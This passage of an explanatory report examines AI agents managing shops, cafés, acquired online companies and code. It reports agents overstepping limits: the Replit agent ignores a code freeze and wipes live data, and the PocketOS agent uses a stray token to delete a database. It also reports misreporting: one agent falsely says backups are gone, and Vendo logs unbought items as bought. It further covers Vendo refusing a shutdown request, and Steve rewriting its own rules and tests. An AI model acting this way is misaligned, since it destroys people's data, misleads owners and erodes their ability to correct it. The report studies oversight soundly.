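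Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once. This explains duplicate orders, because Mona loses track of an old order once it drops out of the window. It hardly explains why Mona ordered eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) describes Mona warning a barista about an event for 150 people that was never going to happen, which the context window doesn't obviously explain either.

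Staff could catch the bad orders because they saw the goods arrive, but personnel decisions leave no such physical evidence. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs found in its first report on the two agents as bosses that they had approved all 26 requests for leave and let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning. Luna had also approved a seven-day working week, which in California can oblige the employer, Andon Labs, to pay extra wages.

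### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. The attendance policy called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. Luna then lost track of the handbook. Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are bad at retaining knowledge for months and at acting without a prompt.

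One employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, while working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Only six shifts began on time, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest, and a manager who remembered the policy could have issued a written warning around then. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 go. Luna and the employee also argued about snacks. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna replied "STOP" when the employee announced a trip to the store with nobody else minding the shop.

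Luna responded to some of this over the months with progressive warnings and extra training, Stan reports, but it took no action under the employment contract. Eventually the lab's staff intervened, asking Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit".

Luna found its rules and proposed a warning. TechFeed describes the warning as verbal, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes it as formal. A member of the lab's staff then told Luna that the employee had already been through several formal conversations, including a written warning. After that, Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

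People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. They also carried it out, because Luna had advised that it was best done in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

Headlines such as *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) gave the agent most of the credit. Andon Labs itself wrote that Luna had "needed a nudge", but Luna needed two. The lab's staff, who knew about the lateness, first asked whether the employee was a good fit, which was close to a leading question. They then corrected Luna's mild answer and reviewed a recommendation that they had helped to produce. Such a review can protect an employee from a rash agent, but it is a poor check on the reviewers' own opinion and gives little idea of what they would do with a recommendation they disliked.

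The dismissal may well have been fair. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, thinks a human manager would have acted much earlier, and a remaining colleague told Pirate Wires that the dismissed worker had been unreliable. The same colleague called the job the easiest he had ever had and the boss "a damn near non-entity". Another worker told TIME that the arrangement was sickening but that he needed the job, InternetUA reports.

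Andon Labs then replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. In a later test, GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for flattering its users, chose dismissal in 20% of runs. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that one employee could be dismissed and another with an identical record kept because their employers use different models.

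### A replacement without references

Luna was even less careful about finding a successor. It recommended a candidate who had changed jobs often, which it read as broad experience. According to Barmann, the candidate had also missed the first interview. In each of the 21 replays, which covered seven models, the model also favoured hiring this person.

After Andon Labs reminded the models of what had gone wrong with the previous employee, they proposed checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. But when Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, it gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one referee to confirm the candidate's record before any offer. None did, and the candidate did not get the job.

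This is stronger evidence about AI judgement than the dismissal, where people pushed the agent towards their own view. Here the agent kept returning to the same answer after people gave it good reasons for caution. It accepted the advice to check references, much as the vending agent accepted advice to end its discounts, but then went ahead without them. The reminder had not worked, but a fixed condition did.

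### The employer behind the agent

In June 2026, Petersson told a conference held by the business magazine *Fortune* that the lab's agents were running shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. The shop's history appears to contradict this, since people chose the site and budget, raised the question of dismissal and approved the answer, and vetoed a new hire.

Andon Labs has said that its staff step in only when an agent's decision is illegal or unethical, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. But the lab intervened because an employee kept leaving the shop closed and Luna, the agent, would not deal with it. Luna's tolerance of lateness was neither illegal nor unethical, so the lab's actual threshold for intervening was lower than its stated one. An owner who followed the stated rule strictly would have kept the employee.

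The staff's main protection is their contract. Luna chose them, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay regardless of how much Luna sells. They also have the full protection of employment law. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that the lab wrote at the launch that nobody's livelihood depended "on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now". If Luna underpays someone or schedules an unlawful week, the employee has a claim against Andon Labs, a company with an address and named founders.

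The lab employs the staff, so they have someone to complain to. This doesn't stop the agent from watching them or planning bad rotas, and it protects them only if someone at the company learns of the problem. Employers already have legal duties whatever software they use, and legislators have begun to add duties to oversee AI.

The Stockholm café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry, states in one part that no direct harm has occurred and in another that the café has led to violations of labour rights. The inspection is better evidence, though it covers the workers' conditions and not the customers' safety. An academic at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The company that operates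 the café is the obvious place to start, but he was also pointing out that without an organisation around the agent to notice its mistakes, somebody may get ill before anyone asks who is to blame.

### Human review as a "mirage"

Andon Labs does not expect people to keep this role. *When Your Boss Is a Bot*, from The Northern Voices, quotes its stated mission as building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The company also calls human review a "mirage" as a source of safety. Its argument is better than it sounds, even though its own staff had to point out that an employee kept turning up late.

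Andon Labs had already concluded in 2025, when it had only a handful of vending machines, that reading all of its agents' output by hand would become unsustainable, and it used other AI agents to help with oversight. Human reviewers also cost money and slow a business down, and Petersson expects firms with "basically no humans in them at all" to undercut those that keep their staff. If he is right, owners will cut back on review even if they value it, because their rivals have done so. A society that relied on human review would then lack other safeguards just when agents had become capable enough to do serious damage. The lab therefore wants to build automated safeguards now and test them in real businesses, while failures do little damage, such as the loss of a few trays of eggs, and people are still around to notice them.

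This argument does not require today's agents to be good managers. The same 2025 report found that they were clearly not ready to run businesses alone and that none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human intervention. Petersson estimates that AI could already replace an entire vending business, and that it could replace a retailer like Walmart in about two years and a health care company in five.

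The shop and the café support the point about volume, because human review was slow even under favorable conditions. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, and a research company was studying every decision it made, yet nobody pressed for a decision until an employee had been late 17 times. An owner of 50 such shops would presumably have taken longer.

They offer less support for replacing the reviewers with AI. All seven models in the replays approved the doubtful candidate, so an overseer built on any of them would probably have done the same. Using a different developer's model would not have helped. An AI overseer would also cost money, and on many days the café does not earn enough to pay for the one agent it has.

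Ordinary software looks more promising. The table lists the faults that people dealt with alongside simple checks that might have caught them. The checks are illustrations, and Andon Labs reports using only the check on references.

| Fault | Who dealt with it | Possible automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| 11 late arrivals missing from the formal record | Lab staff | Compare clock-in times with the rota and alert a person at the third late arrival |
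| 120 eggs and no stove | Baristas | Hold any order for an ingredient that is not on the menu |
| Job offer without a reference | Lab staff | Block the offer until a person has logged a reference |
| Seven-day working week | Lab staff | Refuse any rota that breaks a legal limit |

None of these checks needs a clever model or much human time, which supports the lab's call to build safeguards early. But they are easy to design in hindsight, after a barista or a researcher has noticed something odd. A menu check written before the café opened might well have covered quantities but not stoves. People were useful because they noticed faults that nobody had planned for, and the lab has not shown an automated system that does this.

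These businesses can't show whether competition will eliminate human review, since a café with fewer than ten purchases a day is not undercutting anyone. Human review may disappear from larger firms for the reasons Petersson gives, but that is a forecast about what owners will choose, and law or insurance could change their choice. Calling review a mirage could hasten its end by giving owners a respectable reason to stop paying for it. Based on the evidence from San Francisco and Stockholm, automated checks should at first supplement people, who have so far caught more problems than the agents have.

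Petersson suggests that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business in parallel and see where it fails. A company that did this would learn which safeguards it needed before it gave any agent the power to hire or spend.

### The Fortune trial

Before the June conference, about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* tested another of the lab's agents, Vendo, which was assigned to buy essential items for the attendees. They immediately tried to break it, but Vendo turned down requests for firearms, marijuana and edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on the hotel's notepaper that named senior *Fortune* staff and presented a request as official. Vendo rejected the letter, an improvement on the vending agents that had accepted a fake board decision.

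A staff member then asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and Vendo refused. Lichtenberg writes that this gave Petersson "visible pause", though Petersson then joked about a self-preservation instinct.

Vendo's refusal may have been good sense, and on its own it does not show that Vendo wanted to survive. Vendo had just seen a forged instruction from the same group of people, and an agent that shuts down whenever a stranger asks would let any prankster or competitor close the business. The refusal would be alarming if the request had come from someone with clear authority over the agent, but Lichtenberg does not report that the staff member had any.

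The practical problem was that the agent made the decisions. A responsible person needs a way to stop an agent without having to persuade it, such as cancelling its card or switching off its server. Andon Labs could presumably have stopped Vendo this way, but an employee in the shop who saw it doing something dangerous might only have been able to ask it to stop.

Vendo was also overwhelmed by dozens of simultaneous requests and lost track of several orders. Its notes listed some items as bought when it had not bought them. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time.

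### Offering the system to others

Slashdot reports that Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform. The announcement came on the same day that Slashdot summarised the account of the shop without customers. The timing was unfortunate, but the shop's poor sales need not deter buyers with a better location or a simpler business. Petersson admits that the agents do best at simple operations such as vending machines.

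For the people who work under such agents, who owns the business matters more than the software. Andon Labs can afford to guarantee wages in a shop that loses money because it gets research and publicity in return, and its engineers read the agent's logs and publish what they find. A shopkeeper who rents the same agent to save on a manager's salary would have to provide the contracts and review the logs, and would have a financial reason to review as little as possible.

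## Online companies bought for an AI to run: Skyfall's Steve-001

Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco and Toronto, buys online companies that already have customers and hands them to a network of AI agents called Steve-001. Andon Labs, by contrast, built its shop and café from nothing. By November 2026 Steve was running three of the acquired companies, and one had more than doubled its monthly revenue. Steve has also rewritten some of its own operating rules, so an owner who understood the system may no longer understand it two months later.

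### From one purchase to three

In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small subscription software company for up to $1 million and try to double its revenue within six months. People's work would be limited to signing the purchase documents, setting up the AI systems, opening bank accounts and payment pages, and filing tax and regulatory papers. Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, previously co-founded Maluuba, an AI lab that Microsoft bought in 2017.

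BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Pasupalak wanted a firm that its owner ran alone or with one to five workers, who would get a "generous departure package". He also acknowledged that AI could not replicate the management of human relationships in a business. Stanciuc points out that Skyfall has not said whether anyone worked at the companies it bought. If any workers did leave, Skyfall lost the people most likely to spot problems early, as the baristas in Stockholm did with the eggs.

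The plan had changed by November 9, when Skyfall AI introduced Steve to the public. Skyfall now owned three businesses instead of one, and a human owner set the direction and made the critical decisions, whereas the July plan had left people only paperwork. In the same announcement, Skyfall offered $2 million to buy five more start-ups and run them "100% autonomously". That conflicts with the human owner's role, because an owner who has to approve the important decisions is an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, one level short of an observer.

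### How Steve divides the work

Specialist agents do the daily work. A growth agent looks for customers and sales, an engineering agent changes the software, and a coordinating agent, which Skyfall calls the orchestrator, settles disagreements between them.

The agents plan with what Skyfall calls a code world model, a program built from the company's records that represents how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another. Before spending more on advertising, Steve can use it to compare a cheap campaign that attracts many visitors but few buyers with one aimed at people who are likely to pay. A proposal can include a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence, and Steve later compares the forecast with the result.

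Written forecasts could save an owner a lot of reading. If Steve is 80% confident in each of 50 forecasts and only 25 come true, the owner knows that Steve's judgement is poor without examining any adverts. This works only if the owner can see all the original forecasts, including any that Steve later tries to change.

Every action must pass through a policy engine, software that checks it against an ordered list of rules. The engine checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall's example, refunds of up to $30 go out automatically and larger ones wait for the owner. The engine also labels each decision with the rule it applied, which is a good start on an audit log.

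Checking the type of decision is better than only limiting spending. For example, a rule that held all invoices to new customers would have stopped the Bottleneck Labs agent from billing strangers. The effect on customers is harder to check. The size of a refund is a number, but someone has to estimate whether an email will mislead its readers. If an agent makes that estimate, the engine is relying on the agent it is supposed to restrain.

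### Two months of results

Stanciuc reports that monthly revenue at one business rose by 127.7%. At another, it was still 3% lower than when Skyfall bought the company. Steve had run the third business for only a week. Skyfall released these figures itself, including the unfavorable one.

The growth figure is hard to interpret without the starting amount. A rise of 127.7% could take a business from $1,000 a month to $2,277, which might require only a few new customers, or from $40,000 to $91,080. Skyfall also measured the growth over "the last quarter", while Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of the increase may have come before Steve took over.

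The 3% shortfall is just as ambiguous. Skyfall describes this business as stable after five years of steady decline, and it is bringing in new customers again. But a company whose revenue shrinks by 1.5% every month loses about 60% in five years and 3% in two months. Based on the published figure alone, Steve could have halted the decline or changed nothing. Monthly revenue from before and after the purchase would show which.

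The reported figures also leave out costs. Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 to run the models behind its seven agents for 72 hours, or $400 per agent. At that rate, one agent would cost about $4,000 a month. Steve may cost more or less to run, but a business whose revenue grew from $2,000 to $4,554 a month could easily be losing more money than before. A company can also raise its revenue by spending money on advertising.

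Skyfall also has not published how many hours people spent on approvals and repairs. It had a team of 25 in July. If even a few of them watched three small companies closely, the results partly reflect their work, and a customer who later rents Steve would not get the same attention.

Even full accounts would not show that Steve caused the growth. A new owner, with or without an AI manager, often improves a neglected business by raising an old price or fixing a broken sign-up page. To test Steve's effect, Skyfall could randomly choose which of the five further companies it buys Steve takes over immediately and which a hired manager runs for the first six months, then compare profits. Five companies are too few for a precise answer, but the comparison would provide the first real baseline.

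In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and was told to grow it as much as possible. After 24 hours it had gained five users and no new revenue, and had lost $447. It made some sound changes to the software but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The comparison with Steve is weak because this trial lasted only a day, while Steve had two months and far more elaborate software. Still, taking over a working business does not by itself make growth easy.

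### The amusement park

Skyfall's research suggests that two months is too short to judge an AI manager. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) describes a business simulator in the style of the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon. The player manages a park on a 20-by-20 grid and tries to make it as valuable as possible. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic, and simulated guests then spend the day in the park. The guests get hungry, dislike long walks and behave slightly differently every time.

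Expert human players beat the best AI agents by a factor of 11.4 in the easy version, which lasts 50 days. The medium version lasts 100 days and adds research, which requires players to prepare for needs weeks away. The factor rose to 15.3 in that version. The agents failed to learn how the park worked even with 100 practice days in which they could experiment, undo their actions and write notes for later.

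The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The agents could also see only the last five days and actions, a limit that no human player had. The human lead also depends on the game. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that language models had already overtaken people on Vending-Bench, though only one person had played it.

Pasupalak told *Forbes* that "the AI's success on it gave us confidence," in a remark about RollerCoaster Tycoon quoted in Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. The published study, however, mostly reports failure. He may have meant systems that Skyfall built later, since the code world model is an attempt to fix this weakness in planning, but the November announcement includes no park score for Steve.

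The weakness matters because a short-sighted manager can look excellent for two months. For example, an agent that emails every customer a daily discount may raise sales in September and October but cause cancellations in January.

### The task that nobody would take

During a routine update to one company's website, the growth agent asked the engineering agent to deploy the new version, which means putting it online. The engineering agent sent the task straight back, and the two kept passing it to each other because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access needed to deploy anything.

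Steve eventually ended the loop by changing its own harness, the software around its models. It added a rule that the coordinating agent reviews such conflicts and decides who does what. By contrast, the vending agents Claudius and Seymour Cash ended their nightly exchanges only after people gave them stricter instructions.

It was a sensible change. Most human firms have the same rule, which sends departments that can't agree to a manager. The change also saved the owner from sorting out a trivial dispute.

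Yet the same rule could also cause harm. Suppose the engineering agent sends back an update because the new checkout page fails its tests. This looks like the earlier conflict to the coordinating agent, with one agent pushing for deployment and the other refusing. If the coordinating agent favours getting the work done, the faulty page goes online. The old arrangement was wasteful, but it accidentally prevented updates from going out while an agent objected.

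### Who supervises the rules

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a research agent that can change its entire codebase, including the instructions that steer it. Steve does something similar inside companies with paying customers. It can update its code, skills, world model and tests, as well as how its agents are arranged. In one case it tested several versions of the emails that customers receive at different stages, then rewrote its instructions to follow the versions that performed best.

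The most worrying part is that, according to Skyfall, the loop can change which tests Steve uses to check a result. Steve could then pass by getting better or by making the tests easier, and the scores would look the same. This could happen without bad intent. Dropping a test that often fails for unimportant reasons is a reasonable way to save time, but Steve could then miss a real problem that the test would have caught.

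A carelessly designed system that can rewrite its harness might remove the points at which it has to ask a person. Skyfall addresses this risk with a policy engine that governs Steve's changes to itself and requires improvements to stay within the owner's limits. But the engine combines rules that the owner set with rules that it "learnt over time". Skyfall does not explain who approves a learnt rule or which kind takes precedence when they conflict. In many systems with ordered rules, such as firewalls, the first matching rule applies, so changing the order can change the outcome even if the wording stays the same.

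Small changes can also add up. If the system could adjust the $30 limit on automatic refunds, it might raise it by 10% a week because customers liked quick refunds. No single increase would alarm anyone, but after 26 weeks the limit would be about $358. A ceiling that only the owner can change would prevent this, provided it is set in software the agents cannot edit.

The owner's difficulty is partly a lack of time for review. Reviewing a rule change takes much longer than reviewing a refund, because the reviewer has to imagine all the cases in which the rule will apply. A rule can also affect thousands of later decisions, so an owner with half an hour a day for review would probably spend it best on rule changes. Skyfall's announcement does not state whether a person approved the deployment rule before it took effect or only heard about it afterwards.

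Reversing a change can be hard. *Agentic Harness Engineering*, a paper on coding agents that improve their own set-ups, proposes keeping every editable part in a separate file, so that people can see each change and undo it. It also proposes that the agent attach a prediction to every edit, to be checked against later results. Both ideas would help in a business. But once Steve has built ten further changes on top of the deployment rule, removing that rule may break them, and undoing a change does not take back emails that customers have already read.

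If a customer complained in December about a misleading email from October, an auditor would need to see the rules in force on the day it was sent. For each relevant change to those rules, the auditor would need the old and new wording, the problem that prompted it, the name of any person who approved it and the tests Steve was using at the time. The auditor would also need to know that Steve could not edit the record. Steve's log links each change to a problem and to its effects in later runs, which covers a fair part of this. However, an improvement in those effects does not show that the change was harmless, because a misleading email may increase sales.

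Skyfall also plans public dashboards that display each company's goals, decisions and changes to the harness. Few competitors offer anything comparable. In *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Zinner (2026) searched for agent-run operations whose records an outsider could inspect and found only a handful. Most operations published no history of their decisions or mistakes. Skyfall's dashboards will hide the companies' names, however. This keeps curious visitors from distorting the sales figures, as they did at Luna's shop, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing a dashboard with what customers experienced.

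### An app from 2,000 interviews

Two smaller trials reveal more about the human work behind such businesses, because their accounts list it. In the first, an intern at Listen Labs, which sells customer interviews that companies can run through its software, told an agent to create a viral app with the help of such interviews. Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* describes what followed.

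The agent first asked 200 people about everyday frustrations. It developed 100 product ideas from their answers, tested them in further studies and chose an app that scored users' looks from a photo. In testing, 78% of people called such a score actively harmful. The agent then turned the product into StyleFits, which suggests outfits, haircuts and colours. It cut the price from $5 to $3 for eight reports after people compared the app with ChatGPT, which they could use for free. The agent ran 2,000 interviews in two weeks.

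StyleFits took in $1,293 from more than 400 paying customers and spent $2,000 on advertising, so each customer brought in about $3 and cost about $5 to find. The advertising figure doesn't include the cost of the interviews or the 163.2 million tokens that the agent used. Listen Labs, which has an interest in showing that interviews work, admits that the business is not profitable. StyleFits still attracted far more paying customers than the online businesses run by the agents of Bottleneck Labs or Andon Labs.

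The interviews also worked as a form of review. Potential customers objected to the attractiveness score early on, and the agent took the objection into account. But they could object only to what they saw, and an agent does not always use the feedback it gets. An early study had suggested that people needed to trust the app before they would pay, but the agent ignored this until it rediscovered it several studies later.

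"Zero-person" is an exaggeration. The agent could not open a Meta advertising account, which required a selfie and an identity document, or enter the live keys that connected the app to its payment processor and database. Whenever it needed a person, it wrote a task and someone at Listen Labs carried it out. Those employees could have refused, but they acted more like assistants than supervisors. An employee could paste in a payment key at the agent's request without considering whether the app should be charging anyone.

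### An owner who stopped replying

Running Unattended is a one-agent business with a budget of $100 and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. Its owner set up the accounts, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back, according to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*. The agent, called Tally, works in scheduled sessions and publishes its own log.

Running Unattended's *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026) reports that the business had earned nothing and spent nothing by day 15. It had switched from selling guides for other agents' owners to selling visual effects for video games, and two strangers had opened the checkout page and left. The agent had also published two false statements, which it later corrected. One promised delivery "right away" when customers would have had to wait hours for an email.

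The owner had not answered a message since day 2, although he did carry out one request without replying. His silence held up the business because the online store Tally wanted to use blocks automated browsers at sign-up. Tally decided to "plan around what I can do myself" and put the product on its own website the next morning. This was harmless here, and even enterprising, but an absent owner unintentionally teaches an agent to avoid steps that need him, and the agent will then also avoid the moments when he would have looked at what it was doing.

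Like Steve, Tally has started to write rules for itself. It had been ending most sessions after about four minutes, usually on the grounds that the remaining work depended on the owner. Under its new rule, it must record a reason if it stops before 45 minutes, and it reviews those reasons every week. The rule is easy to inspect because Tally announced it in public, but Tally both wrote it and checks its own compliance.

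Tally's log also notes that when the agent runs in the cloud, its off switch, a file named STOP, works only if the agent obeys it. The $100 on the card and the narrow permissions on the agent's access keys are the real limits on the damage. They hold even if the owner stops reading messages, which mattered in this case.

### The steps that still need a person

Together, the three ventures show fairly concretely what the agents could not do, or what their owners did not let them do.

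| Step | Where a person did it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the company | Skyfall | Someone has to sign the documents |
| Opening bank accounts | Skyfall, Running Unattended | The owner has to deal with the bank |
| Opening an advertising account | Listen Labs | Meta asks for a selfie and an identity document |
| Connecting live payments | Listen Labs | The agent could not enter the keys |
| Joining an online store | Running Unattended, still waiting on day 15 | The store blocks automated browsers |
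| Filing taxes and regulatory papers | Skyfall, under its July plan | Skyfall reserved legal duties for people |
| Approving larger refunds and spending | Skyfall, if the owner sets such a rule | The policy engine holds the action |

Experiments that ban human help depend on some of these steps too. Andon Labs supplied the bank and payment accounts for its 15 online businesses before the experiment started. Faisal reports that one of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, refused to accept websites' terms of service, which may have caused it to miss some opportunities.

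Some items may soon come off the list, since an agent called Manfred already has a bank account. Most of them check a person's identity, which someone can prove without knowing anything about the business. These checks are still useful because they give customers and courts a name to look for. But they mostly happen at the start, and only approving refunds and spending makes the owner look at what the agents are doing from week to week. Tally's owner had finished most of his part by day 2. In the second week, the agent ran all 28 of its scheduled sessions, and he answered none of its messages.

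## Software changes no one reviewed: coding agents that deleted company data

Programmers started using AI agents earlier than shopkeepers did, so software companies have had more time to find out what goes wrong. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Coding agents deleted one small business's live database in July 2025 and another's in April 2026, though both businesses got their data back. Nobody had approved either deletion, because the software let the agents go ahead without asking.

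### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent more than 100 hours in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. He was "vibe coding", describing the software in plain language and leaving the agent to write it. He began posting about the project on July 13, his fourth day, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent deleted data on day nine, July 18.

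By then Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was to change nothing. The agent's directives included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as a message to the agent, which still had direct access to the live data because Replit apps at that time used a single database for testing and for real records. SaaStr had not realised this and accepts some of the blame. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

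When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. It also told him, falsely, that the data was gone for good because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback function that also reverses changes to the database, according to The Stack. SaaStr recovered the data, but the agent's answer nearly discouraged it from trying. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation and was probably guessing. Lemkin had just watched it ignore his orders, yet he still half believed what it said about the backups, which shows how strong automation bias can be in an emergency.

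Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, and said the agent would be restricted to the development database by default. He also promised easier restoration, agent access to the documentation, and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes but not make them. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

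### PocketOS: nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, April 24, 2026. Some news reports date it to the following day, when Crane published his account.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this, it needed an access token, which programs use in place of a password, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing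 that it also allowed every other operation. With one command, the agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and "didn't verify", and it listed the rules it had broken. The press called this reply a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen, cautions that an agent can write a fluent explanation unrelated to what caused its action, which makes the session log better evidence.

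One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which are instructions to the tool that tracks versions of code. Deleting storage at a hosting company is not a git command. The agent interpreted the rule as covering the deletion when it apologised afterwards, but when a rule is written in a prompt, the agent decides what the rule covers.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had disappeared from the database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

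The data was back by Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive agree that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of the two making contact. But Crane had alerted Railway on social media within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway restored the data from off-site copies that it keeps for disasters such as a fire at a data centre, which Crane had not known about.

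Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's reply that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, though the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane wanted limits on what it can do. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work on the live site, so a narrower one might still have been able to delete the database.

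Railway admitted fault in how it handled deletions. A person who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command through the API, the interface for other software, deleted the volume immediately. Railway's staff knew about this difference, and an employee explained it in a help forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, to a customer who had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. Immediate deletion made sense when the programs using the API were scripts that someone had written and tested for one purpose. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups.

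At least four companies had a part in the loss. PocketOS stored the token, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway supplied the API. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" while repairing the API. Of the four, the rental firms had a contract only with PocketOS, as far as Crane's account shows, and Crane spent Saturday answering to them.

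### More code than anyone can read

No reviewer received a request to approve either deletion, so neither can be blamed on reviewer fatigue. Owners let agents act without approval partly because checking every action has become impractical.

Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times the daily volume of 2024. In May, Claude's share had been just over 80%, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The prospectus does not define a contribution, so part of the jump from eight to 45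 may come from a change in what Anthropic counted.

Suppose that in 2024 an engineer spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code. At the same pace, reading eight times as much code would take four hours a day, and reading 45 times as much would take 22.5 hours. In half an hour, the engineer could read about 2% of the larger amount, less than the 8% that the reviewer in the invented firm read.

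The figures imply that people at Anthropic no longer read each line of code as closely as they did in 2024, unless they have given up most of their other work. They do not show that the code is badly reviewed, because the share of code written by AI does not determine how well it is checked. A company could let AI write nearly everything and still examine all of it with tests, other software and a few careful people. More code also does not mean proportionately more change to the product. In an internal poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that output had grown roughly fourfold, about half the growth in merged code.

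Approval rates are just as easy to misread. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, a little below the 97% the company reported in August. If five of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who refused 30 at random would approve 97% and catch, on average, 0.15 of the five dangerous requests. The worse reviewer has the lower approval rate, so the rate alone is almost useless for judging the quality of review. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is much better evidence.

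Anthropic found that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. A plan describes the agent's next stretch of work, while a permission request usually shows one command, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. Those sessions contribute little or nothing to the 97%, so the figure describes work where people are still asked for permission.

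Agents also behaved in ways that should have made users more careful. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log in March, an agent met a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens to use. The PocketOS agent did much the same a month later. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent attempted a migration, a change to a database's structure, on a live system. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeager models that take initiative their users did not intend. This fault is more ordinary than rebellion and harder to spot because the agent is trying to finish the job.

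### What the safeguards cost

Separating test systems from live ones would have protected SaaStr. This requires running two databases and keeping their structures the same, and some faults appear only when the software runs on real customer data. PocketOS's agent was already working in a staging environment, but the separation failed because the agent could read a file containing a key to the live system.

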